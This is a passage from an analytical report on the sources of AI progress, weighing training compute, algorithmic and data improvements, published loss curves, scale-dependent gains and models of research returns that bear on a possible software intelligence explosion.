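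That is far below the 5x trend. If GPT-4 took about 10^25 FLOP in early 2023, growth of 5x a year would have brought the largest runs to nearly 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. A model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP used less than ten times GPT-4's compute, which means compute grew by less than 1.9x a year. Every central estimate of algorithmic progress is higher than that, so Kaplan's claim is easy to believe for such models.

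The statement covers only "most" models, however, so the strongest ones may be exceptions. In the forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN noted that the 10^26 figure includes post-training, and Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more. The figure for a single run also omits much of the compute that laboratories use. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning.

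Kaplan and the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues can both be right. The study measured how well models predicted text up to 2023, whereas Kaplan is describing overall capability in a later period, when reinforcement learning produced large gains. The share of growth due to algorithms also depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is correct. If training compute grows 5x a year, algorithms supply 41% of the logarithmic growth in effective compute if they improve 3x a year and 59% if they improve 10x. They supply more than half whenever they improve faster than training compute grows.

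### What the loss curves show

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published figures that bear on the combined rate. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers use such figures in shared safety standards. Kaplan's article, published twelve days later, includes the equivalent curve for Anthropic.

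A model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is calculated on text the model has not seen. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). OpenAI's figure for GPT-4o is 0.904, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is 0.761, which corresponds to about 47%.

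OpenAI tested 13 models on internal code it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times.

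Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, an average of about 0.020 a year. It has since fallen to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and, in November, to 0.225 for Anthropic's latest unreleased model. From April to November, the loss fell at a rate of about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast as before. Counting an unreleased model makes recent progress look faster, though, because the earlier points are mostly released models.

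The two companies' levels are not comparable, because they use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. The same problem can affect the trend within one company. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Mowshowitz nevertheless doubts that the recent drop is an artefact.

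Pretraining loss also misses everything that happens in post-training. Anthropic scores models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 机器之心 gives these scores alongside the losses:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
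| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and beat GPT-4.5 despite a worse loss. Capability scores also didn't speed up in 2026 to match the fall in the loss of OpenAI's models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers suggest models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, so benchmark scores could have risen quickly in years when the loss barely moved. They made the suggestion in a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its reports.

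### Why loss cannot separate compute from algorithms

A simplified scaling law shows the difficulty. Let C be training compute and G the compute efficiency gain, so that G × C is effective compute. Then

L = E + K / (G × C)^γ

where E is again the loss that no model can remove, and K and γ are constants. The loss L depends only on the product G × C. A developer that trains with 15 times the compute and old methods reaches the same loss as one that uses 5 times the compute and methods 3 times as efficient. To divide the credit, an analyst must know C for each model, and OpenAI has not published it. Raschka says he would love to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

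Even the combined gain is hard to infer from a loss curve, because the estimate depends on the loss floor, E. With γ at 0.15, a value chosen only for illustration, OpenAI's fall in loss from 0.904 to 0.761 implies about 3x more effective compute if E is 0, about 18x if E is 0.5 and about 69x if E is 0.6. The closer a model gets to the floor, the more effective compute each further reduction takes. A sevenfold steeper fall in loss therefore does not mean that effective compute, let alone algorithmic efficiency, grew seven times as fast.

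The AI company Magic has published the kind of chart that can separate algorithmic gains from growth in hardware. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* plots loss against training compute for Magic's models and calculates how much compute Magic's recipe would need to match other developers' models. It measures loss per byte of text to remove differences between tokenizers. On unseen mathematics problems, the calculated saving is 15x against Nemotron 3 Ultra and 127x against DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are Magic's claims about its own product, and a recipe with more mathematics in its training data would do well on this test without being equally efficient elsewhere. But the method is sound, and OpenAI and Anthropic could apply it to their own models.

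Without such data, the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss has several possible explanations. In a LessWrong comment, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing power almost at once. If so, much of the fall is delayed progress, some of it from raw compute, and the average rate over the whole period would be a better guide to the future than the recent rate. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.057 a year, roughly a third of the recent rate.

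Anthropic's case may be different. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration.

### Compute and algorithms together

If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year. A hundredfold gain then takes ln 100 / ln 15, or 1.7 years. It would take 4.2 years from algorithmic gains alone and 2.9 years from growth in training compute alone.

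If growth in training compute halves in logarithmic terms, its annual factor falls from 5x to the square root of 5, about 2.24x. This is realistic, as it is close to the 2.5x growth in the computing power of chips sold. The table shows what happens in this case if algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, or 10x as in Epoch AI's best guess.

| Annual growth in training compute | Effective compute with 3x algorithms | Years for 100x | Effective compute with 10x algorithms | Years for 100x |
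|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 15x | 1.7 | 50x | 1.2 |
| 2.24x | 6.7x | 2.4 | 22x | 1.5 |
| None | 3x | 4.2 | 10x | 2.0 |

If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, the slowdown adds about nine months to each hundredfold gain. That efficiency would have to grow 6.7x a year to keep effective compute growing 15x a year despite the slowdown. The table probably understates the delay because it holds the rate of algorithmic progress constant. Laboratories with fewer new chips would also have less compute for experiments, which could slow that progress.

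Effective compute must grow 10x a year to increase a hundredfold every two years. As long as training compute grows 5x a year, algorithms need to improve only 2x a year, and all seven central estimates exceed that. If compute growth falls to 2.24x a year, algorithms need to improve about 4.5x a year, which only the three highest estimates reach.

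## Which improvements produced the gains

Estimates of algorithmic progress give a rate per year, as if better methods arrived steadily and helped every training run equally. Whether AI-run experiments could sustain that rate depends on what produced it. If the gains came from hundreds of separate inventions, AI agents could sustain the rate by making more. But if most of the gains came from running a few old inventions on ever larger computers, extra research labour would do less to sustain it.

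### What single improvements are worth

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to trace the gains to particular methods in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They released it in November 2025 and revised it in November 2026. The revised totals are much lower and replace the earlier ones.

One study sought to explain the 22,000-fold gain implied by the trend that Ho and colleagues found. It started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and used ablations, experiments that swap one component for an older version and retrain the model. The extra compute the altered model needs to reach the same loss measures how much the newer component improves efficiency.

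| Newer choice | Older choice | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW, a rule for updating the parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling | Layer normalisation | 1.09x |
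| Various schedules for the size of updates | One another | under 1.05x |

The combined gain was smaller than the product of the individual gains, which is how analysts usually estimate it. Multiplication predicted that reversing four of the changes at once would reduce efficiency by 3.55x, but the measured reduction was 1.33x, or 2.7x on another reading of the same runs. For the whole step from the leading language models of the mid-2010s to a modern Transformer, multiplication predicts a 21.7x gain, and the measured gain was 7.9x. Removing one component leaves others that were designed to work with it, so its individual contribution looks too large. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T.

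Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so their gains were estimated from other studies. The main one is mixture of experts, which divides part of a network into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Its estimated gain is no more than 2x. Together, the untested improvements add less than tenfold, which leaves the total for small models below 100x, far short of 22,000x.

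### Two changes that matter more at scale

The missing gains could come from scale-dependent improvements. To check, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading language models before 2017, over a range of sizes. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and stores information about the earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer processes all the tokens in a passage together and uses a mechanism called attention to compare each token directly with every earlier one.

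In the first version of the paper, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10^16. The growth follows from the curves that relate loss to compute. For each kind of network, they fitted

L − E = A · C^(−α)

where L is again the loss, E its floor and C the training compute, and A and α are constants. In the revision, α is 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained with C. Dividing that by C gives the efficiency gain G:

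G(C) ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C^0.39

Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's training compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Later refinements made almost no difference to the slope, since a 2017-style Transformer has an α of 0.089. The choice between AdamW and gradient descent also made almost no difference to it.

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divided extra compute between adding parameters to a model and training it on more text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan advised putting most of the growth into parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. These are called Chinchilla proportions, after the model DeepMind trained to demonstrate them. The two rules give similar results at the small budgets Kaplan's team studied,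 but following the older one wastes more and more compute as budgets grow. Switching to the newer rule reduces the compute needed by less than tenfold for most budgets up to 10^24 FLOP.

The revised paper extends these curves to 2023 training budgets and estimates a total gain of 3,360x since 2012. The change from LSTMs to Transformers contributes 352x and the adoption of Chinchilla proportions 3.7x, which leaves about 2.6x for everything else. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The first version estimated a total of 6,930x for 2023 and 21,400x for 2025, for which it assumed training budgets of about 10^23 FLOP.

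A gain of 3,360x over eleven years is about 2.1x a year, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated 2.8x. The difference compounds to a factor of about 6.5. Better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens and many small untested innovations could all have contributed to this difference.

### Progress bought with compute

If these results hold, a good part of "algorithmic" progress came from building larger computers. The fitted curves imply that if training compute grows 5x a year and nobody discovers anything new, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would still grow by 5^0.39, or about 1.9x, each year. If compute grew only 2.24x a year, the advantage would grow about 1.4x a year. A forecast that assumes slower compute growth but unchanged algorithmic progress would therefore be too optimistic.

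*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay by James Tillman of the research group Forethought, uses the first version's figures to show the size of the effect. If training compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been 155x instead of 21,400x. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and the one-time switch to Transformers would still have provided nearly all of the gain.

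The measured rate also depends on which older method an analyst uses for comparison. If a laboratory trains ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers with an unchanging recipe, its efficiency gain over LSTMs grows exponentially, but its gain over ordinary Transformers stays at 2x, under the paper's assumption about mixture of experts. Measured against ordinary Transformers, the growth rate is therefore zero. A laboratory that has already switched to Transformers and trains them in good proportions cannot make either change again, so its next hundredfold gain has to come from somewhere else.

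The extrapolation is the weakest part of this argument. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the experiments ran from 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, with the LSTM runs stopping below 10^17. Extending the results to 10^23 assumes that the straight-line trends continue for another five orders of magnitude. The experiments were small because the team had little compute, and the final set took three days on eight GPUs.

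Over that distance, small errors in slope produce large errors in the total gain. If the true difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller than measured, and the curves still passed through the observed losses at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as low as 485x or as high as 35,860x. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain is more reliable than the total, because it held in every variant that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried.

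The assumption that mixture of experts gives a constant 2x gain may even understate how much algorithmic gains depend on scale. Forethought cites one study that found a 7x gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20x at 10^20, and in both the gain grew with compute. The studies differ on how fast it grows, but 2x looks too low for large models.

### The Chicago experiments

*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a separate 2025 study by Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), also concluded that the largest improvements depend on scale. It sorted well-known improvements by whether they help at every size or mainly in large models, and estimated the gains from published results. For example, the best earlier system for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, while a Transformer that did at least as well took 3.3 × 10^18,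 about 23x less. The study's range for the Transformer is 20x to 50x, compared with 3x to 46x in the study by Ho and colleagues. Its estimates are 7x to 11x for mixture of experts and 4.8x to 7x for sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Improvements that work at any size, such as rotary encoding and layer normalisation, bring about 1.7x each.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, summarised his team's findings by attributing perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to scale-dependent improvements. That percentage overstates their dominance. Multiplying the team's estimates for each group and comparing the logarithms of the products gives 86% to 89%, close to the 88% in the revised paper by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues. This agreement is less significant than it seems, because the Transformer dominates both calculations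 and the combined gain from several improvements seldom equals the product of their individual gains.

The XLab team also trained small versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 at two sizes, adding one improvement at a time. A value below 1x means the change made training less efficient.

| Improvement | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
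| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| FlashAttention | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention, layer normalisation and rotary encoding together | 3.48x | 1.80x |

The first two rows fit the theory. Both methods harmed the smaller model and were nearly neutral in the larger one, though neither produced a gain at a size the team could test. The other rows fit it less well, because improvements that should work equally well at every size lost much of their value when the model roughly doubled. The combined gain fell by almost half, though Sanderson and colleagues describe the decline as slight. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend in either direction, and each run stopped after 50,000 of the about 600,000 steps needed for full training.

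FLOP counts also leave out some of the benefits of such improvements. FlashAttention rearranges the attention calculation so that a chip moves less data in and out of its slower memory. It saves almost no operations, yet it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. Multi-query attention greatly reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, this technique made long inputs practical in 2019 with some loss of quality, which later variants mostly recovered. Such improvements let developers use computers they could not otherwise have used well, so the benefits may appear in the statistics as growth in training compute.

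None of these experiments covers post-training, where the evidence on scale dependence is thinner. Reinforcement learning works poorly on a model too weak to ever succeed at a task, because it has no successes to reward. Forethought notes that small models also stop improving at a lower level than large ones. This suggests that the gains depend on scale, but nobody has published a measurement of how they change with compute.

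### Better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge attributes most of the gains to better training data. He compares Meta's Llama 2 with Qwen3, a much stronger model from Alibaba. Their architectures and training set-ups are almost identical, he argues, but Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which other models had written, often to teach a particular skill. Millidge also mentions the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, which each have revenue of about $1 billion, most of it from AI laboratories as far as he can tell.

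Millidge says his argument rests on experience in the field and lacks detailed evidence. He proposed testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same amount of compute, to see which change mattered more.

Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, newer data brought a 12.0x efficiency gain (1.51x a year) and newer model recipes a 3.7x gain (1.24x a year).

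Switching fully from 2019 data and methods to those of 2025 gave a gain of 1.57x a year. Over six years that compounds to about 15x, much less than the 44x you get by multiplying 12.0 by 3.7. At 1.57x a year, a hundredfold gain would take about ten years.

The total gain and its split between data and methods could both change at larger scale. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, so careful filtering helps it a lot. A large model can also learn from lower-quality text, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times. Forethought cites a paper that found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. But Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite another study that claimed a 10x gain for its own dataset in runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, though most common web datasets were within 3x of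 one another.

The choice of benchmark matters too. In Patel and Han's experiments, the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than an older collection of web pages linked from Reddit. The benchmarks mostly used multiple-choice questions in ordinary web prose, so they didn't test much of what a model can learn from the Pile. The experiments also left out synthetic data and text written by experts, which are central to Millidge's case.

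### Progress at a fixed size

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition that holds data and model size nearly constant. Since 2024, entrants have competed to train a model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss on the same web text in the least time. They use the same eight GPUs, and the organisers publish full details of every record. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* combines these records with an estimate of the original GPT-2's training compute and finds that efficiency grew about 1.6x a year from 2019 to 2026, or roughly 30x in total.

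Also counting improvements in data raises the total to about 300x, or 2.2x a year. Much of the extra tenfold came from using data better. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, whereas later teams had enough text to use each passage once. Gundlach suspects that better data quality alone, with the amount of data held fixed, contributed about 2x to 4x.

The 1.6x rate nearly matches the 1.58x that Gundlach derived from the first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for models trained with about 10^18 FLOP, though he calls the match suspicious. From 2019 to 2023, the years both sources cover, the paper's method gives a total gain of 2.85x and the speedrun gives 6.77x. The speedrun may overstate useful progress, since some of its tricks are fitted to one model size and one target. Gundlach found similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, slightly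 larger in the small model. Steady invention can therefore improve efficiency without growth in compute, but progress at this size has been much slower than most estimates for frontier models.

Ho thinks that data and scale dependence were both important but is not convinced that they fully explain the estimated gains. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so his best guess of 10x a year implies a millionfold gain between two models with fairly similar designs. Distillation can greatly reduce the training compute a model needs, and DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. But some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found rapid progress. Ho thinks better data is the more likely reason that capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute grew little.

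Data improvements may also suit AI-run experimentation better than changes whose benefits depend on scale. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted by Patel and Han, says that many past improvements to training text look like things automated researchers could find by trial and error. But improvements found in small models must also work in large ones, and there is a limit to how much filtering the same web pages can help.

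### How much growing compute inflates the estimates

Scale dependence matters most to forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which training compute would stay nearly fixed. These forecasts depend on r, the returns to research, which analysts estimate by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. If some of the measured efficiency gains came from growing compute, the estimate of r is too high.

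Tom Davidson, also at Forethought, agrees in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that this bias exists but expects it to be small. He explains why with an example that uses invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It calculates from its older scaling curve that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. The efficiency gain is 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3x, which he rounds to 3x.

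That figure includes whatever the new algorithms gained from the larger training run. To remove this part, the company would train a model with the 2026 algorithms on only 10^25 FLOP and measure how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match it. If they needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain at constant compute would be 2.5x.

The bias is modest because the company compares each year's algorithms with the previous year's. A scale-dependent method discovered in 2020 is already part of the 2025 algorithms, so its growing value does not count as new progress. Only methods found since the last comparison can inflate the result, and only by as much as compute has grown in the meantime. In a comparison with LSTMs, by contrast, the gain attributed to the Transformer grows with every increase in compute since 2017.

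More frequent comparisons reduce the bias further, and Davidson thinks companies probably make them every few months. If the company in his example made them every four months, with discoveries and compute growth spread evenly over the year, the three results would multiply to about 2.75x, much closer to 2.5x than the annual comparison's 3.3x. Even the annual comparison's bias would shorten the estimated time to a hundredfold gain by only about a year, from 5.0 years at 2.5x to 3.8 years at 3.3x.

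This reasoning hardly applies to estimates by outside researchers, who often compare models many years apart. It also covers only the size of each gain, and fixed compute might reduce the number of discoveries too. According to Tillman, larger training runs make scale-dependent methods easier to notice. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM, but at a small scale a researcher might have dismissed it. With compute fixed, AI researchers would have to find such methods while the methods' advantage was still small. Tillman adds that past rates could also underestimate future ones, because the compute available by then might make it possible to test methods that nobody can test today.

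In an earlier exchange that Josephson reports, Davidson argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress had not slowed even though few organisations could afford the largest runs. Josephson answered that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains. If he is right, a laboratory that already had a great deal of hardware could keep finding these gains for some time without adding more.

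In *Updates from METR report*, two weeks before his essay on scale dependence, Davidson (2026) still considered it possible that progress would be much slower without growth in training compute. He counted METR's finding of "no foreseeable bottlenecks" at Anthropic as evidence against that, but the finding doesn't test the possibility directly because Anthropic's training compute has been growing.

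The companies could measure the gain from each new training recipe fairly cheaply. They would train a model with the new recipe at the previous model's scale and publish the result beside the old recipe's scaling curve. Repeating this at several smaller scales would show whether the gain grows with compute and how fast. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Tillman and Davidson, argues for publishing such data, which the companies currently keep private.

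## Diminishing returns and how much efficiency is left to gain

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. If later ones take more work, a laboratory has to keep expanding its research just to hold efficiency growth steady. AI agents could do the extra work, so further hundredfold gains depend on how fast their labour grows compared with the difficulty of finding improvements.

### A toy model

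Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the problem with an imaginary lab with a fixed number of chips. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling needs 6 papers, which two researchers write in 3 months. The third needs 18, which four researchers write in 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers doubles each time, because the number of papers needed triples.

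If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on. Each is a quarter shorter than the one before, so an endless series of them would take eight months in total. The boundary between speeding up and slowing down is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last, so that every doubling takes two months.

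### What r measures

Economists describe the same process with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for innovation in general. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency A. E is the current research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work.

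Efficiency grows at a constant rate only if the growth in E^λ exactly offsets the fall in A^(−β). If g_A and g_E are the continuous growth rates of efficiency and research effort, that means β · g_A = λ · g_E, or

g_A = r · g_E, where r = λ/β

Efficiency therefore grows at r times the growth rate of research input, so doubling the cumulative input multiplies efficiency by 2^r. In the toy model, r is 0.63 when each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before, and 1.71 when it takes 1.5 times as many. Returns diminish in both cases. An r above 1 only means that difficulty rises more slowly than efficiency.

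The evidence that r stays roughly constant is indirect. Forethought points to transistors and solar panels, whose costs fell by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, over decades in which research spending also grew exponentially. There is also a theoretical argument that if a field contains many independent problems that vary enormously in difficulty, each doubling of effort should solve about the same number of new ones. Eth and Davidson still consider the form of the equation one of the more likely sources of error in their analysis.

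### Estimates from past research

If efficiency grew steadily at 3x a year while research input grew at 2.5x a year, r is ln 3 / ln 2.5, or about 1.2. If the same growth in research input had produced efficiency gains of 10x a year, r would be about 2.5. A higher estimate of past efficiency gains therefore raises the estimate of r.

The best data come from computer chess. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, record how much each change improves its play. Epoch AI converted those improvements into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research input by the number of tests run on proposed changes. It estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so r could still be slightly above 1.

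For four other fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress. It started with a wide range of plausible values for r and updated that range using the average. It measured research input by the number of publishing authors. Forethought lists the central results and adds a rough estimate for algorithms in general.

| Field | Measure of research input | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
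| Linear programming (an optimisation method) | Publishing authors | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | Publishing authors | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed | Publishing authors | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (logic puzzles) | Publishing authors | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | Programming jobs and computing degrees | about 4 |
| Whole US economy | National research effort | 0.25 to 0.32 |

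None of the four estimates based on authors is statistically different from 1. For image recognition, the 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is weaker still. It divides a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers. The gains vary widely around that median, and nearly half of the algorithm families studied hardly improved over several decades.

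The threshold of 1 also applies only loosely to some of these fields, because the feedback in the toy model depends on how much compute a laboratory needs to run AI researchers. The image-recognition data instead measure the compute used in training, and the reinforcement-learning data measure how much experience a system needs.

Forethought puts r for AI software at about 1 to 4, higher than most direct estimates because it includes two factors they omit. Post-training methods and faster ways of running models multiply the gains from better training, and some advances give models new abilities instead of reducing the compute needed for old ones. Eth and Davidson think each factor could raise r by up to a factor of two. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware, where researchers could no longer count on more computing power for their experiments. These adjustments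 are judgements, and the final range includes both outcomes of the toy model.

The published estimates of r may also assume too little past progress. Epoch AI notes that some of them use efficiency gains of about 3x a year, which Eth and Davidson consider too conservative. Replacing 3x with Epoch AI's best guess of 10x, with research input unchanged, would roughly double r. Correcting for the bias from scale dependence would instead lower r.

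### Keeping up the old rate

Efficiency can keep growing at its past rate whatever the value of r, provided research input grows fast enough. An r above 1 is needed only if AI is to make progress accelerate without new hardware. Writers on this subject often treat these two possibilities as one.

For efficiency to grow by a factor of *a* each year, research input must grow by a factor of *a*^(1/*r*) each year. If *r* is 1.2, a 3x yearly gain in efficiency requires input to grow 2.5x a year, and a 10x gain requires 6.8x.

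| r | Yearly input growth for 3x gains | Yearly input growth for 10x gains | Input growth for each hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.8x | 27x | 720x |
| 1.0 | 3.0x | 10x | 100x |
| 1.2 | 2.5x | 6.8x | 46x |
| 2.0 | 1.7x | 3.2x | 10x |
| 4.0 | 1.3x | 1.8x | 3.2x |

No laboratory could hire people fast enough to match most of the growth rates in the third column. A team of 1,000 that grew 6.8x a year would have about 316,000 people after three years.

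AI agents could provide a very large increase in research input all at once. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips used to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But a one-time increase produces a limited number of gains. At an r of 1.2, a thousandfold rise in cumulative research raises efficiency about 4,000x, which is less than the 10,000x needed for two successive gains of 100x. Further gains require research input to keep growing, either because the laboratory adds chips or because its agents become more efficient.

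### What feedback adds

Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount of AI labour is proportional to efficiency times hardware. Research input then grows at the rate g + h, where g is the growth rate of efficiency and h that of hardware. Putting this into the equation for r gives

g = r · (g + h)

g = r · h / (1 − r)

for any r below 1. If hardware grows 2.5x a year, h is ln 2.5, or 0.92. With r at 0.7, g is 2.14, so efficiency grows about 8.5x a year and a hundredfold gain takes just over two years. Without the feedback, the same growth in hardware would raise efficiency by only 1.9x a year.

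Labour is the only research input here, whereas real laboratories also need computing power for experiments. The illustration still shows that AI could sustain very fast progress without an intelligence explosion, as long as hardware keeps growing.

The result is extremely sensitive to r. With the same hardware growth, efficiency grows 2.5x a year if r is 0.5, about 4x if r is 0.6 and 39x if r is 0.8. A hundredfold gain every three years requires an r of about 0.63, and one every two years requires 0.72. That difference in r is smaller than the standard error of the chess estimate, the most precise one available.

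If hardware stops growing, h and the steady rate are both zero, but progress would fade gradually. Forethought describes a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet efficiency still rises about 30-fold in a little under a year.

When r is above 1, growth accelerates even on fixed hardware, because each gain in efficiency adds more research capacity than the next gain requires. At an r of 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a month, the first hundredfold gain takes about five months and the next takes a little over two. At an r of 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before.

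Taken literally, the equation gives infinite efficiency at a finite date. One thing that prevents this is *generation time*, the time taken by one cycle of the feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth towards a vertical asymptote is impossible unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. If developers needed at least a week to produce each new generation of AI researchers, there could be at most 52 generations a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but efficiency would stay finite.

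Training runs for leading models have often taken months, which seriously limits how quickly one generation can follow another. Forethought suggests that laboratories could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten their runs. After a 30x gain, for example, a developer could cut a two-month run to about 20 days and still have ten times the effective compute. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, need no new training run. These methods would reduce the delay, but a developer that keeps shortening its runs gives up some of the capability that longer ones would have produced.

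### How much room is left

The value of r must eventually fall to zero, because at some point no better method will exist. Nobody knows how far away that point is, but the human brain gives a rough minimum for the efficiency that is possible.

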